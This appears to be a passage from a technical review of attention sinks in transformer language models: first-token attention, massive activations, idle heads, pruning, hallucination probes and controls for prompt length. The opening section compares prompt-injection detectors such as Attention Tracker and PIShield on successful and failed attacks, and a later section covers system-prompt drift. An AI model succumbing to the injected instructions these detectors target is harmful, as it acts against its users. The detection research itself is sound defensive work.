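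They compared Attention Tracker with four other methods that read a model's internal state. One was PIShield, a classifier trained to detect injections from the internal vector at the last prompt position.

| AUROC | Qwen, attack succeeded | Qwen, attack failed | Gemma, attack succeeded | Gemma, attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

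Attention Tracker was the best of the five detectors at detecting attacks that worked, on both Qwen and Gemma, although its scores over all attacks look mediocre for a detector (0.794 on Qwen and 0.707 on Gemma). The result on successful attacks is some of the best evidence for the view, because attention measured before the reply correlated with what the model then did.

Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that successful and failed attacks may also differ in wording, length or type. They replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions that succeeded. These stronger versions made up 234 of the 569 successes on Gemma but only 53 of the 800 on Qwen. The gap between successes and failures was about 0.25 on both models, so the replacements probably don't explain most of it. Showing that the attention caused the behavior would require an intervention.

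Gupta and Tembey used the same kind of ratio as the original code, with the user's task and the untrusted text as the two spans. Neither span includes the first role token, the other template tokens or the system message, so the detector would give the same score however much weight those tokens received.

### What the chat template does to attention on the user's text

Wang and colleagues hid a sentence in a long, irrelevant document and asked eight open models to find it, keeping the text the same and changing the template. Most of the chat versions did worse than their base models when the prompt used a chat template, and removing the template recovered most of the loss. In the worst case, the model reproduced 99.3% of the hidden sentence's keywords without the template and 84.7% with it.

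In the head that the researchers examined, applying the template also lowered the share of attention on user tokens in every model and raised the share on the start of the answer, which was already in the prompt. The researchers left template tokens out of these shares, so the measured fall is relative to the BOS token and the start of the answer. The role tokens may have received any amount of attention that the figures don't show.

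To test whether the shift mattered, they reduced the weight on everything except the user's text, in one head per layer. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, this raised recall from 92.1% to 93.8%, less than half the way to the 95.8% it reached without the template. On DROP, a reading test that also requires arithmetic, the score fell slightly, from 46.2 to 45.8. The intervention reduced the weight on the role tokens, the BOS token and the partial answer together, so it can't show which of them had received too much.

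Results from Llama-3 and Gemma-2 are a problem for the view that attention weights show what the model is using. Their attention to user tokens also fell, yet they found the hidden sentence every time in documents under 4,000 tokens. A model can apparently attend less to the user's text and still extract everything the task requires.

Wang and colleagues also used the attention measure to pick out training examples whose answers depended on the user's text, and marked those examples with a special token. Only about 10% of the instructions in the popular ShareGPT dataset were marked. Llama-2-7B trained on that dataset found 70% of the hidden keywords when the prompt included the token, compared with 34% after ordinary training. Its score on a general chat benchmark dropped from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10, although most of the other models they trained had smaller drops or improved. The measure is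 useful for detecting reliance on the user's text, but again it uses the head that attends most to that text.

### Attention to the system prompt over a long conversation

Chatbots often stop following their system prompt as a conversation gets longer. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Llama-2-70B-chat talk to each other for eight rounds, with system prompts such as "Always reply in French". At each round, the researchers asked a test question and scored the answer with code. The model followed its system prompt less and less as the rounds went on.

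They then added up the weight on the system prompt in one head of the smaller Llama-2-7B, over 12 conversations. This total stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one reply to the next. If attention were uniform, the prompt's share would shrink with every token, whoever wrote it. A 100-token system prompt would get half the weight at token 200 and a twentieth at token 2,000.

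*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) uses this steady shrinkage to explain the drift, and its experiment also supports attention decay as the cause. Li, Liu and colleagues saw stretches within replies where attention stayed level. These don't fit uniform attention well, though one head is weak evidence for or against it. Both papers found that adding attention to the instructions improves adherence. Li, Liu and colleagues raised the system prompt's share of attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, so that with $k=0.5$ a share of 0.20 becomes 0.45. For the same drop in score on a general knowledge test, this worked as well as or better than two alternatives. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, a boost that grew with context length did no better than a constant one in multi-turn conversations, and the extra attention also led the model to echo its instructions.

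The first token is a possible confound. Li, Liu and colleagues leave formatting tokens out of their notation, but their formula treats the system prompt as the first tokens in the sequence. If the span they measured included the BOS token, an attention sink on that token could account for much of the system prompt's share of attention.

*HIPO* (2026), a method for training models to prioritize the system prompt over the user's message, has a similar difficulty. It measures attention at the last prompt position and reports the shares that go to the system prompt, the user prompt and the farthest fifth of the prompt. However, it selects heads by how far back they attend. A head that puts all its weight on position 0 attends as far back as possible, so this rule favors heads dominated by a sink unless the researchers remove the first token beforehand. The paper acknowledges that attention weights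 are not strict causal proof.

### Why the most attended token is a poor guide

Bollepally and colleagues did not remove the first token or the template. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, averaged over the whole reply, attention divided like this:

| Part of the sequence | Share of attention |
|---|---|
| Template tokens, including the system instructions | 44.7% |
| BOS token | 34.8% |
| Reply so far | 14.7% |
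| User's message | 5.8% |

The system instructions and formatting were the same in all 200 conversations, so apart from random sampling, the replies could differ only because the users' messages did. The messages influenced the replies far more than their 5.8% share of attention suggests, perhaps partly through template tokens after each message that already held some of its content. Someone who equated attention with focus would wrongly conclude that the model almost ignored the user.

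The informative result was that, within the message, emotional tokens received 1.89 times as much attention per token as the others. The difference was largest in layers 10 to 15, close to where a simple classifier could best identify the emotion from the model's internal vectors. The researchers identified emotional tokens by their vectors at layer 11, which may partly explain the overlap. They describe attention as showing how the model allocates processing, and leave testing its causal influence to future experiments.

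Three other papers take similar precautions. *AgentWatcher* (2026) uses attention to find the text behind an agent's action, but notes that sink tokens typically receive disproportionately high weights. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) combines attention across heads, layers and output tokens, and trains a system to locate the guiding instruction from the result, rather than treating individual weights as explanations. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) tracks attention per token to the task description during fine-tuning, and calls the association between this attention and behavior descriptive.

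Attention weights contain information about what a model is using, but the useful signals in these studies come from selected heads or particular spans of content, usually compared across two conditions, and not from finding the token with the most weight. Even if the im_start marker at position 0 in a Qwen model received 90% of the weight in most heads, for harmless prompts and attacks alike, Attention Tracker could still tell the two apart by how the other 10% was divided.

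## The view that heads park unneeded attention on the first token

The most common explanation for a share as large as 90% is that the head has nothing to do at that position. Heads specialize, so one that links objects to their verbs, for example, has no use at a comma. Its total attention can't drop to zero, though, because softmax weights have to add up to 1. During training, the model makes the first token a place where surplus weight does little harm. If this is right, a large weight on the first token usually means that the head is idle, and is weak evidence about whether the first token matters to the reply.

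### The arithmetic of an idle head

Suppose a head at the last prompt position can attend to the first token and 100 others. The others are all irrelevant and have scores (often called logits) of 0. If the first token also scored 0, every token would get a weight of about 0.01 and the head would output the average of 101 value vectors. That average would have no bearing on the reply, but the layer would still add it to the vector at the last prompt position.

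If the first token scores 7 instead, its weight is

$$\frac{e^{7}}{e^{7}+100}=\frac{1096.6}{1196.6}\approx 0.92,$$

and the other 100 tokens share the remaining 0.08. If the first token's value vector is also close to zero, the head outputs only about a twelfth of what it would output without the first token. Each layer adds its heads' output to the vector that is already there, so an output near zero leaves that vector almost unchanged.

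Now suppose that one of the 100 tokens is relevant and scores 10. The first token still scores 7, but its share falls to 0.05, because $e^{10}$ is about 22,026. Intermediate scores show what the first token does for the head:

| Score of the relevant token | Weight on the first token | Weight on the relevant token | Weight on the relevant token with no first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
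| 4 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.996 |

Most of the head's attention stays on the first token until another token scores about 7. Without the first token, a weak match with a score of 4 would get over a third of the weight.

### From "null attention" to attention sinks

The idea goes back to two papers from June 2019. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, ran GPT-2 small on sentences from Wikipedia. On average, 57% of attention went to the first token, and in some heads over 97% did. An even split would have given the first token about 14% in a sentence of average length. They called this "null attention" and left it out of their analysis because they wanted to study grammar. Their impression was that tokens attend to the first one by default when nothing else in the sentence is relevant.

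Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, tested a similar idea on BERT's separator token, which received over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10. At the separators, heads gave more than 90% of their weight to the separators themselves. If the separator were collecting a summary of the passage for other heads to read, these heads should have attended broadly over the passage instead. Another head connects direct objects to their verbs and picks the right verb 87% of the time. At words that aren't nouns, it attends mostly to the separator. Clark and colleagues suggested that attending to the separator is a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing.

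They also estimated that, from layer 5 onward, slightly changing the attention weight on the separator would change BERT's predictions very little. A year later, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the value vectors these large weights multiply are short, which helps to explain why.

A softmax weight is never exactly zero, so a head can only approach a no-op. In the example with 100 other tokens, a lead of 9.2 leaves them 1% of the weight, and a lead of 11.5 leaves them 0.1%. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) links this limit to extreme values in other parts of the network, which make it hard to store the model's numbers at low precision. Training produces these values because it pushes the softmax inputs higher and higher as it brings heads closer to a no-op.

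Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) coined the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted chatbots to handle very long conversations without running out of memory. Keeping the keys and values of only the most recent tokens limits memory use but makes predictions much worse. On a 65,000-token book, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept only the last 1,024 tokens. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better.) Keeping the first four tokens and the last 1,020 lowered it to 5.40.

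The first four tokens of a book can hardly help to predict a word tens of thousands of tokens later, and replacing them with four line breaks worked almost as well as keeping them. Xiao and colleagues attribute the failure to the softmax denominator. In the example above, deleting the first token cuts the denominator from 1,196.6 to 100, so every other weight grows twelvefold. A head that added almost nothing now adds twelve times as much irrelevant content, and this happens in many heads at once. Xiao and colleagues also suggest that models use the first tokens as sinks because every later position can attend to them.

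Models differed in how much they depended on these tokens. Llama-2-7B's perplexity fell from 3,360 with no initial tokens to 11.88 with one and 9.59 with four. Falcon-7B's fell only from 17.90 to 12.12 with one, and keeping more didn't help.

Clark and colleagues estimated that a small change in one attention weight on the separator would hardly matter in BERT. Losing the first tokens ruined Llama-2, but that is a different intervention, because deleting a token makes the softmax redistribute all of its weight to the other tokens. A sink token can therefore be essential to the model even if it contributes almost no content.

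### A key that suits almost any query

To act as a sink, the first token needs a high score whatever the current query is. Gu and colleagues examined how Llama-3-8B achieves this. The score can be rewritten using the lengths of the query and the key and the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$s=\frac{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert\cos\theta}{\sqrt d}.$$

The first token's keys are much shorter than those of other tokens, which on its own would pull its scores toward zero. But the angle between the first key and most queries is small, which more than offsets the shorter length.

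For example, suppose $d=128$ and the query has length 20. If the first token's key has length 5 and a cosine of 0.8 with the query, it scores about 7. An ordinary key of length 20 scores 0 if it is at a right angle to the query, and about 10 if its cosine is 0.28. These are the three scores in the earlier example. The relevant token scores highest despite a much looser alignment because its key is four times as long as the first token's.

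Gu and colleagues compare the first token to a bias in the keys, a fixed term that can take attention weight regardless of the text. Because the first token's value vector has a small norm, that weight adds little to the output. The sink depends little on the text's meaning. When they gave Llama-3-8B random tokens, the sink rate was still 91%, compared with 99% for natural text. In small models they trained from scratch, the sink appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 steps into a 20,000-step run, so it forms early in pre-training, long before any chat training.

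How training shrinks the value norm is less clear. Su and colleagues describe a proposed feedback loop in which heavy attention to a token shrinks its values, which makes it a better sink and attracts still more attention, but they list the cause of the shrinkage as an open problem. The role of the softmax is better supported, since Gu and colleagues found no sinks in models of up to a billion parameters whose attention weights didn't have to sum to 1.

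If heads attend to the sink when they are idle, the same head should do so on some texts and not on others. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) reports such a head in Llama-2-7B, head 26 of layer 16. It is dormant on Wikipedia articles, where its attention goes to the sink, and active on code from GitHub, so tests on Wikipedia alone might wrongly suggest that it does nothing.

### Massive activations

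The first token's unusual keys and values come from a few very large numbers in its internal vector. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found such numbers in many models. In Llama-2-7B, a layer's output for a short sentence contains about 40,000 numbers with a median size of 0.2. At most four are massive, and the largest is around 2,600. The massive numbers always appear in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

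The researchers set these four massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear. Average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%, and perplexity became infinite. Zeroing four activations of ordinary size made no difference. When the researchers instead set the massive activations to their average over 100 texts, accuracy stayed at 69%. The model depends on these activations, but they carry almost no information about the particular text.

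Sun, Chen and colleagues also found that in Llama-2-7B, the sink tokens added nearly the same vector to the attention output at every position, and that this vector was similar for different prompts. A head that attends to the sink therefore adds a nearly constant vector rather than adding nothing. Other parts of the model may rely on that constant, but it can't carry information about what the user asked.

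The chat version of Llama-2-7B also has massive activations at the first full stop or line break. Chat templates often contain line breaks, so in a model like this, some of the unneeded attention may go to a line break in the template instead of the first token.

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) worked out how massive activations turn into attention sinks in the Llama and Qwen families.

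1. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same fixed transformation to it in every prompt. This turns its vector toward a particular direction.
2. One or two early feed-forward networks strongly amplify that direction and produce the massive activations. In Qwen3-8B this happens in layer 7 of 36, the same as the median depth at which *Before Attention Sinks Form* first saw sinks in Qwen3.
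3. Later layers add numbers that are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the massive activations persist until layers near the end cancel them.
4. Before each attention step, the model rescales every vector to a standard length. The massive activations take up nearly all of that length, and everything else in the vector shrinks to almost nothing.

For example, if the first token's vector has 4,096 entries, two of which are 2,600 and 1,500 while the rest are around 0.2, standard rescaling turns the two large entries into about 55 and 32. The others become about 0.004, compared with around 1 for typical entries in an ordinary token's vector. Rescaling therefore almost erases whatever made this token different from other possible first tokens, so its key is nearly the same in every prompt. Heads whose queries lie closer to this key than to ordinary keys become sink heads.

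However, massive activations are only one way to produce a sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different designs. The standard model had a largest activation of 3,818 and a sink rate of 46%. Adding a normalization step after each block cut the largest activation to 520 but left the sink rate at 45%. Replacing normalization with a function that limits each number separately cut the largest activation to 153 but raised the sink rate to 61%. Language modeling was as good as before in both cases. Researchers looking for sinks therefore need to measure the attention itself.

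### The apostrophe head and the over-mixing argument

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a particularly clear case of a head with an idle state, in the first layer of Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise, it attends to the BOS token. The value norms fit this account. They are smallest at the BOS token and largest at the apostrophe, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and almost none otherwise.

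Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks, besides serving individual heads, keep the model as a whole from mixing information too much. Attention averages vectors from different positions, and a deep model repeats this many times. Theoretical work on simplified transformers shows that repeated averaging makes the vectors more and more alike, until the model can no longer tell the tokens apart. A head that attends to the sink avoids mixing in vectors from other positions.

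They express this as a limit on how strongly the final vector at position $j$ can respond to a small change in the starting vector at position $i$:

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}}\right\rVert\le C^{L}\sum_{i=k_0,\,k_1,\dots,\,k_L=j}\;\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\bar a^{(\ell)}_{k_\ell,\,k_{\ell-1}} .$$

The sum runs over every path by which information can travel from $i$ to $j$ through the $L$ layers. Each step of a path has a factor $\bar a$, the attention weight for that step summed over heads, plus a small term if the path stays at the same position. The constant $C$ limits how much one layer can magnify a change. Position 0 can't attend to later tokens, so no path from a later token passes through it, and attention to it leaves less weight for these paths. With one head per layer that gives 0.9 to the first token, the factors of a path that moves between other positions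 three times multiply to at most $0.1^3$, or 0.001.

This is only an upper limit, and the derivation treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a word also changes them. Barbero and colleagues therefore ran a test on Gemma 7B. They changed "the greatest writer" to "the best writer" in a paragraph about Shakespeare and tracked how far the change spread through the model's internal vectors. It spread much more when they removed the BOS token, and attention became smoother in the heads they plotted.

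The test fits the argument, but it used only one pair of texts, and removing the BOS token may have harmed the model in other ways. Removing it from the same paper's small models, which were trained with a BOS token always first, raised their prediction error (validation loss) from 2.69 to 7.56. Some of the extra spread in Gemma could therefore come from the model malfunctioning.

### Two different 80% figures for Llama 3.1 405B

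If sinks limit mixing, larger models should need more of them, because they have more layers and heads. Barbero and colleagues tested this in the Llama 3.1 family, using the first 64 tokens of 170 texts. They counted a head as a strong sink if its sink score for the BOS token exceeded 0.8, a stricter threshold than the usual 0.3.

| Model | Layers | Heads | Heads that are strong sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
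| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.3% |

The paper also gives a figure for the 405B model that is easy to confuse with the 78.3% in the table. Its introduction states that almost 80% of the *attention* in a typical prompt goes to the BOS token, and refers to the section with these measurements. That section reports only the share of *heads*. If 78.3% of heads give the BOS token more than 0.8 of their attention and the rest give it anything from 0 to 0.8, its average share of attention could be anywhere from about 63% to 96%. Almost 80% is therefore plausible, but the paper doesn't report a measurement of it. Both figures concern the BOS token, not the first role marker, and the sample texts shown in the paper are ordinary documents and chat logs without a chat template.

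The trend with size is suggestive, but it comes from only three models. Gu and colleagues compared five model families using the looser threshold, and larger models had clearly stronger sinks in only one of them, Pythia.

Evidence on context length is also mixed. Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters and found almost no sinks with a training context of 128 tokens, but many more with longer contexts. The over-mixing argument predicts this, since attention has more tokens to mix in longer texts. But Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the sink rate in their 7-billion-parameter models was already 42% with a maximum context of 256 tokens, and only 46% with 4,096. When they trained a model to predict only tokens that had at least 1,024 positions before them, the sink rate fell to 13%, even though the largest activation grew tenfold, and perplexity didn't get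 worse.

That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models need sinks to cope with long contexts. Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose instead that sinks help some heads concentrate on nearby words by letting them ignore distant text when it isn't useful. In both explanations, attention to the first token lets a head take in less from the rest of the prompt. They differ on why this helps the model, so the idle-head account doesn't depend on the over-mixing argument being right.

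### Reading a high weight as a sign of idleness

On the sink account, the two heads in the earlier four-head example that attend almost entirely to the first role token are probably mostly idle at the last prompt position, while the other two take information from the question. The role token's high average would then mostly reflect how many heads are idle. It would not mean that the model is focused on the role marker, just as attention to the BOS token when there is no apostrophe does not mean that Gemma's apostrophe head is focused on that token.

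Most of the evidence for this view comes from BOS tokens or ordinary text, so applying it to the im_start marker in Qwen requires some extrapolation. The extrapolation is small because Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that nearly every token in Qwen3-8B's vocabulary develops massive activations at position 0. In Llama 3 and Gemma, the BOS token already occupies that position, so this view gives no reason to expect an especially large weight on the first role marker.

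A high weight on the first token doesn't prove that a head is idle. The head's value norm there might not be small, and even a small, constant contribution could matter to later layers. Comparing the head's weights across prompts helps show whether it is idle, as it did for the Llama-2-7B head that is dormant on prose and active on code. If a head gives position 0 a weight of 0.9 on one question and 0.1 on another, the difference comes from the query at the last prompt position and the other tokens that match it, because the first token's key and value hardly change between prompts.

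## The view that the size of the first token's share is itself a signal

A head that gives position 0 a weight of 0.9 on one question and 0.1 on another takes in much more of the second prompt. Some researchers therefore treat the first token's share as a measure of how much a head takes from the rest of the prompt, though not from which part. This view is compatible with the idle-head account but goes further by treating intermediate values as informative, so that a head at 0.6 should be doing more than a head at 0.9.

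### The first token as a gate

As in the discussion of rescaling, a head's output is $a_0v_0+(1-a_0)\,\bar v$, where $a_0$ and $v_0$ are the weight and value vector of position 0 and $\bar v$ is the rescaled average of the other value vectors. If $v_0$ is close to zero, as it often is for a sink, only the second part is left:

$$z\approx(1-a_0)\,\bar v .$$

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive this result in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* and call $1-a_0$ an implicit gate. If the first token's share is 0.1, for example, the head passes on nine-tenths of $\bar v$. The gate is the same whether $\bar v$ comes from the user's question, the system message or a comma.

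Writing out the softmax shows what opens the gate. If $s_j$ is the score of position $j$ and the prompt has $n$ tokens,

$$1-a_0=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}e^{s_j}}{e^{s_0}+\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}e^{s_j}}=\sigma\!\left(\log\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}e^{s_j}-s_0\right),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}} .$$

The gate is half open when the exponentials of all the other scores add up to the exponential of the first token's score. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves the same kind of identity for a softmax with a learned sink term. That identity is exact because the sink term has no value vector.

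The sum is a weakness if the gate is meant to show that a head has found something, because 1,097 tokens that score 0 open it about as far as one token that scores 7.

Fu and colleagues also tested the assumption that $v_0$ hardly matters. They set the first token's value vector to zero in two Qwen3 models, first in every head and then only in heads whose average weight on the first token exceeded 0.75. The table gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and average scores across nine benchmarks, including MMLU.

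| Model and test | Unchanged | Zeroed in every head | Zeroed in heads above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, average | 70.4 | 64.1 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 75.4 | 50.3 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, average | 66.9 | 65.9 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, MMLU | 79.1 | 74.7 | 79.1 |

In heads where the first token's average share was above 0.75, its value vector made almost no difference, so the gate formula should work well for them. Zeroing that vector in every head lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU score by 25 points, though Fu and colleagues describe this drop as negligible too. In at least some heads with a lower average share, then, the model uses what it gets from the first token, and $1-a_0$ leaves that contribution out. The formula is least secure at intermediate shares, where this view is supposed to add something.

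### Removing heads with a high share

If a head's gate is nearly always closed, removing the head should do little harm. Sok and colleagues removed single heads from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and compared the resulting MMLU accuracy with each head's sink score for the BOS token. Qwen normally has no BOS token, so they used the score for position 0 instead. Removing a high-scoring head left accuracy close to the original. Removing a low-scoring head had more varied effects and sometimes reduced accuracy, especially in Gemma-3-4B, which has only 272 heads.

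The relationship was most reliable in deeper layers. Heads in the early layers of Qwen and Gemma had low scores, but removing any one of them did little harm. Heads in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B had high scores, but removing one occasionally hurt the model. A low share is therefore only weak evidence that a head matters, and outside the deeper layers, a head with a high share may still matter.

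Sok and colleagues then removed many heads at once, starting with the highest scores. These are the results at a pruning ratio of 12.5%, with accuracy averaged over eight multiple-choice benchmarks and shown separately for GSM8K, a set of school math problems that the model has to work through in writing:

| Model | Multiple choice, full model | Multiple choice, pruned | GSM8K, full model | GSM8K, pruned |
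|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.648 | 0.641 | 0.392 | 0.263 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.673 | 0.669 | 0.491 | 0.445 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.649 | 0.643 | 0.861 | 0.317 |

Wanda-SP, a pruning method that uses weights and activations, did worse in all six comparisons. But Qwen3-4B lost almost two-thirds of its accuracy on GSM8K, even though its multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. The researchers had computed the sink scores on MMLU, and a score describes a head only on the kind of text used to measure it. Some of the heads they removed may be dormant on exam questions but active during arithmetic, like the Llama-2-7B head that is dormant on Wikipedia and active on code. Small errors may also build up over a long written solution.

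Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*. They chose heads separately for each prompt and measured how many heads' outputs they could set to zero while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original. They compared choosing heads by average attention weight on the first token with eleven other methods, most of which use the lengths of value vectors or of the head's output.

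| Model | Heads silenced, chosen by first-token weight | Heads silenced, chosen by the best other measure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The results in the right-hand column are inflated because they use the best of eleven measures for each model. Still, a single measure, the average length of a head's output relative to other heads in its layer, was the best of all twelve in 8 of the 14 models.

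The gate formula shows why the first token's share doesn't measure how much a head contributes. The length of the head's output is roughly $(1-a_0)\lVert\bar v\rVert$, and the share determines only the first factor. A head with a share of 0.9 and a $\bar v$ of length 10 has an output of length 1. A head with a share of 0.5 and a $\bar v$ of length 1 has an output of length 0.5, so it contributes less despite its lower share. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also point out that a head can be idle without a high share on the first token if it spreads its attention over several tokens with tiny value vectors.

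These results don't contradict the pruning study, since Sok and colleagues never compared their score with output length. Together, the results and the study suggest that a high share is a fair sign that a head contributes little, and that output length is a better one.

### Predicting hallucinations

A model hallucinates when it gives a fluent answer that is false or that its sources don't support. If heads that should be retrieving information attend to the first token instead, a detector might be able to use that pattern to flag a hallucination before anyone checks the answer.

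The clearest case involves retrieval heads, which copy information from a long text when a model has to find a sentence hidden in it. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) found that when the model failed and made up an answer, these heads attended mostly to the first token. Masking the top 50 of them, about 5% of all heads, brought every model's score on the test below 50.

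*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025) describes a similar pattern. In the heads that best separated hallucinated from grounded answers, attention to the first token was often strong when the answer was hallucinated. Many of these heads also ranked among the model's 25 strongest copying heads, which default to the first token when they find no earlier text to copy. A high share in such a head plausibly means that it found nothing to copy. That inference requires knowing what the head normally does, which an average over all heads would hide.

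Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, built a general detector, SinkProbe, that doesn't need this knowledge. It works as follows:

1. For each head, compute the sink score of every token in the prompt and the answer.
2. Sort the scores and keep the $k$ largest, ignoring which tokens they belong to.
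3. Join these numbers across all heads and layers, and train a simple classifier (logistic regression) to predict whether the answer is a hallucination.

They tested it on four chat models (3 to 12 billion parameters) and seven datasets, two of math problems and five of factual or reading questions. GPT-4.1 labeled the answers by comparing them with reference answers, except on GSM8K, where a program checked them.

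SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, with scores from 0.76 to 0.90. Its lead over the next best detector was mostly around 1%, and the largest was 4.9%. Where it lost, it trailed by up to 6.4%. The small gains are fragile because Binkowski and colleagues report each result at the best of nine values of $k$, and some competing detectors have no such setting to tune. But SinkProbe uses only sink scores, so matching more elaborate attention-based methods is still informative.

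It is less clear how much of this comes from the first token. The highest-scoring token in a head was nearly always in the prompt and was typically the BOS token. Binkowski and colleagues say that this top score already gives a strong signal, but performance rose markedly as $k$ went from 2 to 5, and the lower-ranked sinks increasingly came from the answer. When they pushed the classifier to use few inputs, it kept only 1% to 4% of the scores, so the useful information is in a small selection of heads, as with Attention Tracker.

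### Sinks with large value vectors

Binkowski and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies most on sinks with large value norms. This fits poorly with the idea that sinks have value vectors near zero. If the first token had a large value norm in some heads, the gate formula would fail there, because $a_0v_0$ would be large and a higher share would add to the output instead of suppressing it.

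The evidence for the conclusion is indirect. The researchers compared the length of the attention output in hallucinated and correct answers at tokens that mattered to the classifier. In Llama-3.2-3B, on two datasets, the difference peaked in the same middle layers as the classifier's weights, although the two diverged in some other layers. But output length depends on both attention weights and value vectors. By the gate formula, the output also gets longer when the first token's share falls, even if every value vector stays the same.

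The large norms could also belong to other sinks. The tokens that SinkProbe ranks highly include punctuation, spaces and markers of answer format, some in the answer itself. Fu and colleagues note that punctuation often gathers information from the text before it, so it can't always serve as a place to dump attention. The finding is good reason not to treat every sink as empty, but it doesn't overturn the measurements of small value norms at the first token. Binkowski and colleagues say that their results are correlational and that someone would have to manipulate the sinks to learn whether they cause hallucinations.

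### The effect of prompt length

The gate depends on a sum over all the other tokens, so it opens as the prompt gets longer even if none of the added text is relevant. In the earlier example, the first token scored 7 and 100 irrelevant tokens scored 0, which gave the first token a share of 0.92. With 1,000 irrelevant tokens its share is

$$\frac{e^7}{e^7+1000}=\frac{1096.6}{2096.6}\approx0.52 .$$

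The head detects nothing in either prompt, and its scores are exactly the same for both. Someone comparing the two might still conclude, wrongly, that it had started responding to the content of the longer one.

The gate increases almost sixfold, from 0.08 to 0.48, but the head's output probably grows much less. If the irrelevant value vectors have similar lengths and point in unrelated directions, the length of their average shrinks with the square root of their number, and the output less than doubles in length. This is another reason to prefer output length to the share.

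How quickly the share falls depends on the first token's lead:

| Lead of the first token | 100 other tokens | 1,000 other tokens | 10,000 other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.96 | 0.69 |

Gu and colleagues found the same tendency in real models. The sink rate, averaged over 100 sequences, tended to fall as the sequences got longer, more noticeably at stricter thresholds. In the table, the first token's share for a head with a lead of 7 drops below a threshold of 0.8 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tokens but stays above 0.3.

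Sok and colleagues found that sink scores generally fell as length increased, and fell most gradually in heads that averaged 0.8 or more. They suggest that strong sink heads partly counteract the effect of length. The table shows that the softmax produces this pattern without any adjustment by the head, because the first token's share falls least where its lead is largest.

Prompt length may also explain why Sandoval-Segura and colleagues needed different cutoffs on first-token weight for different benchmarks. To flag 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, they needed a cutoff of 0.077 for MMLU, 0.109 for WinoGrande and 0.265 for PIQA. The MMLU and WinoGrande prompts included five worked examples and the PIQA prompts had none, so PIQA's were probably the shortest. Cutoffs on the heads' relative output length varied only from 0.435 to 0.473.

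SinkProbe could have the same problem. Binkowski and colleagues describe its features as independent of sequence length, but only the number of features is fixed, and their values still depend on length. If hallucinated answers tend to be longer or shorter than correct ones, the classifier could partly be detecting length. Binkowski and colleagues describe no control for this.

### Comparing two prompts fairly

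The simplest control is to compare prompts that have the same number of tokens, model, chat template and token at position 0. The last condition matters because the share can change when the first token does. *BOS Summary* (2026) altered vision-language models so that the BOS token carried information about the particular input, and attention moved from it to the content of the prompt.

If the lengths have to differ, a researcher can convert the share into a lead:

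$$\log\frac{a_0}{1-a_0}+\log(n-1).$$

This conversion gives 7 for both example prompts, which have 100 and 1,000 other tokens. It works when no token is relevant to the head. But if one relevant token scores 10, the extra irrelevant text barely changes the share (from 0.047 to 0.045), while the converted figure rises from 1.6 to 3.9 because the formula adjusts upward for the 900 extra tokens. Comparing prompts of equal length is safer.

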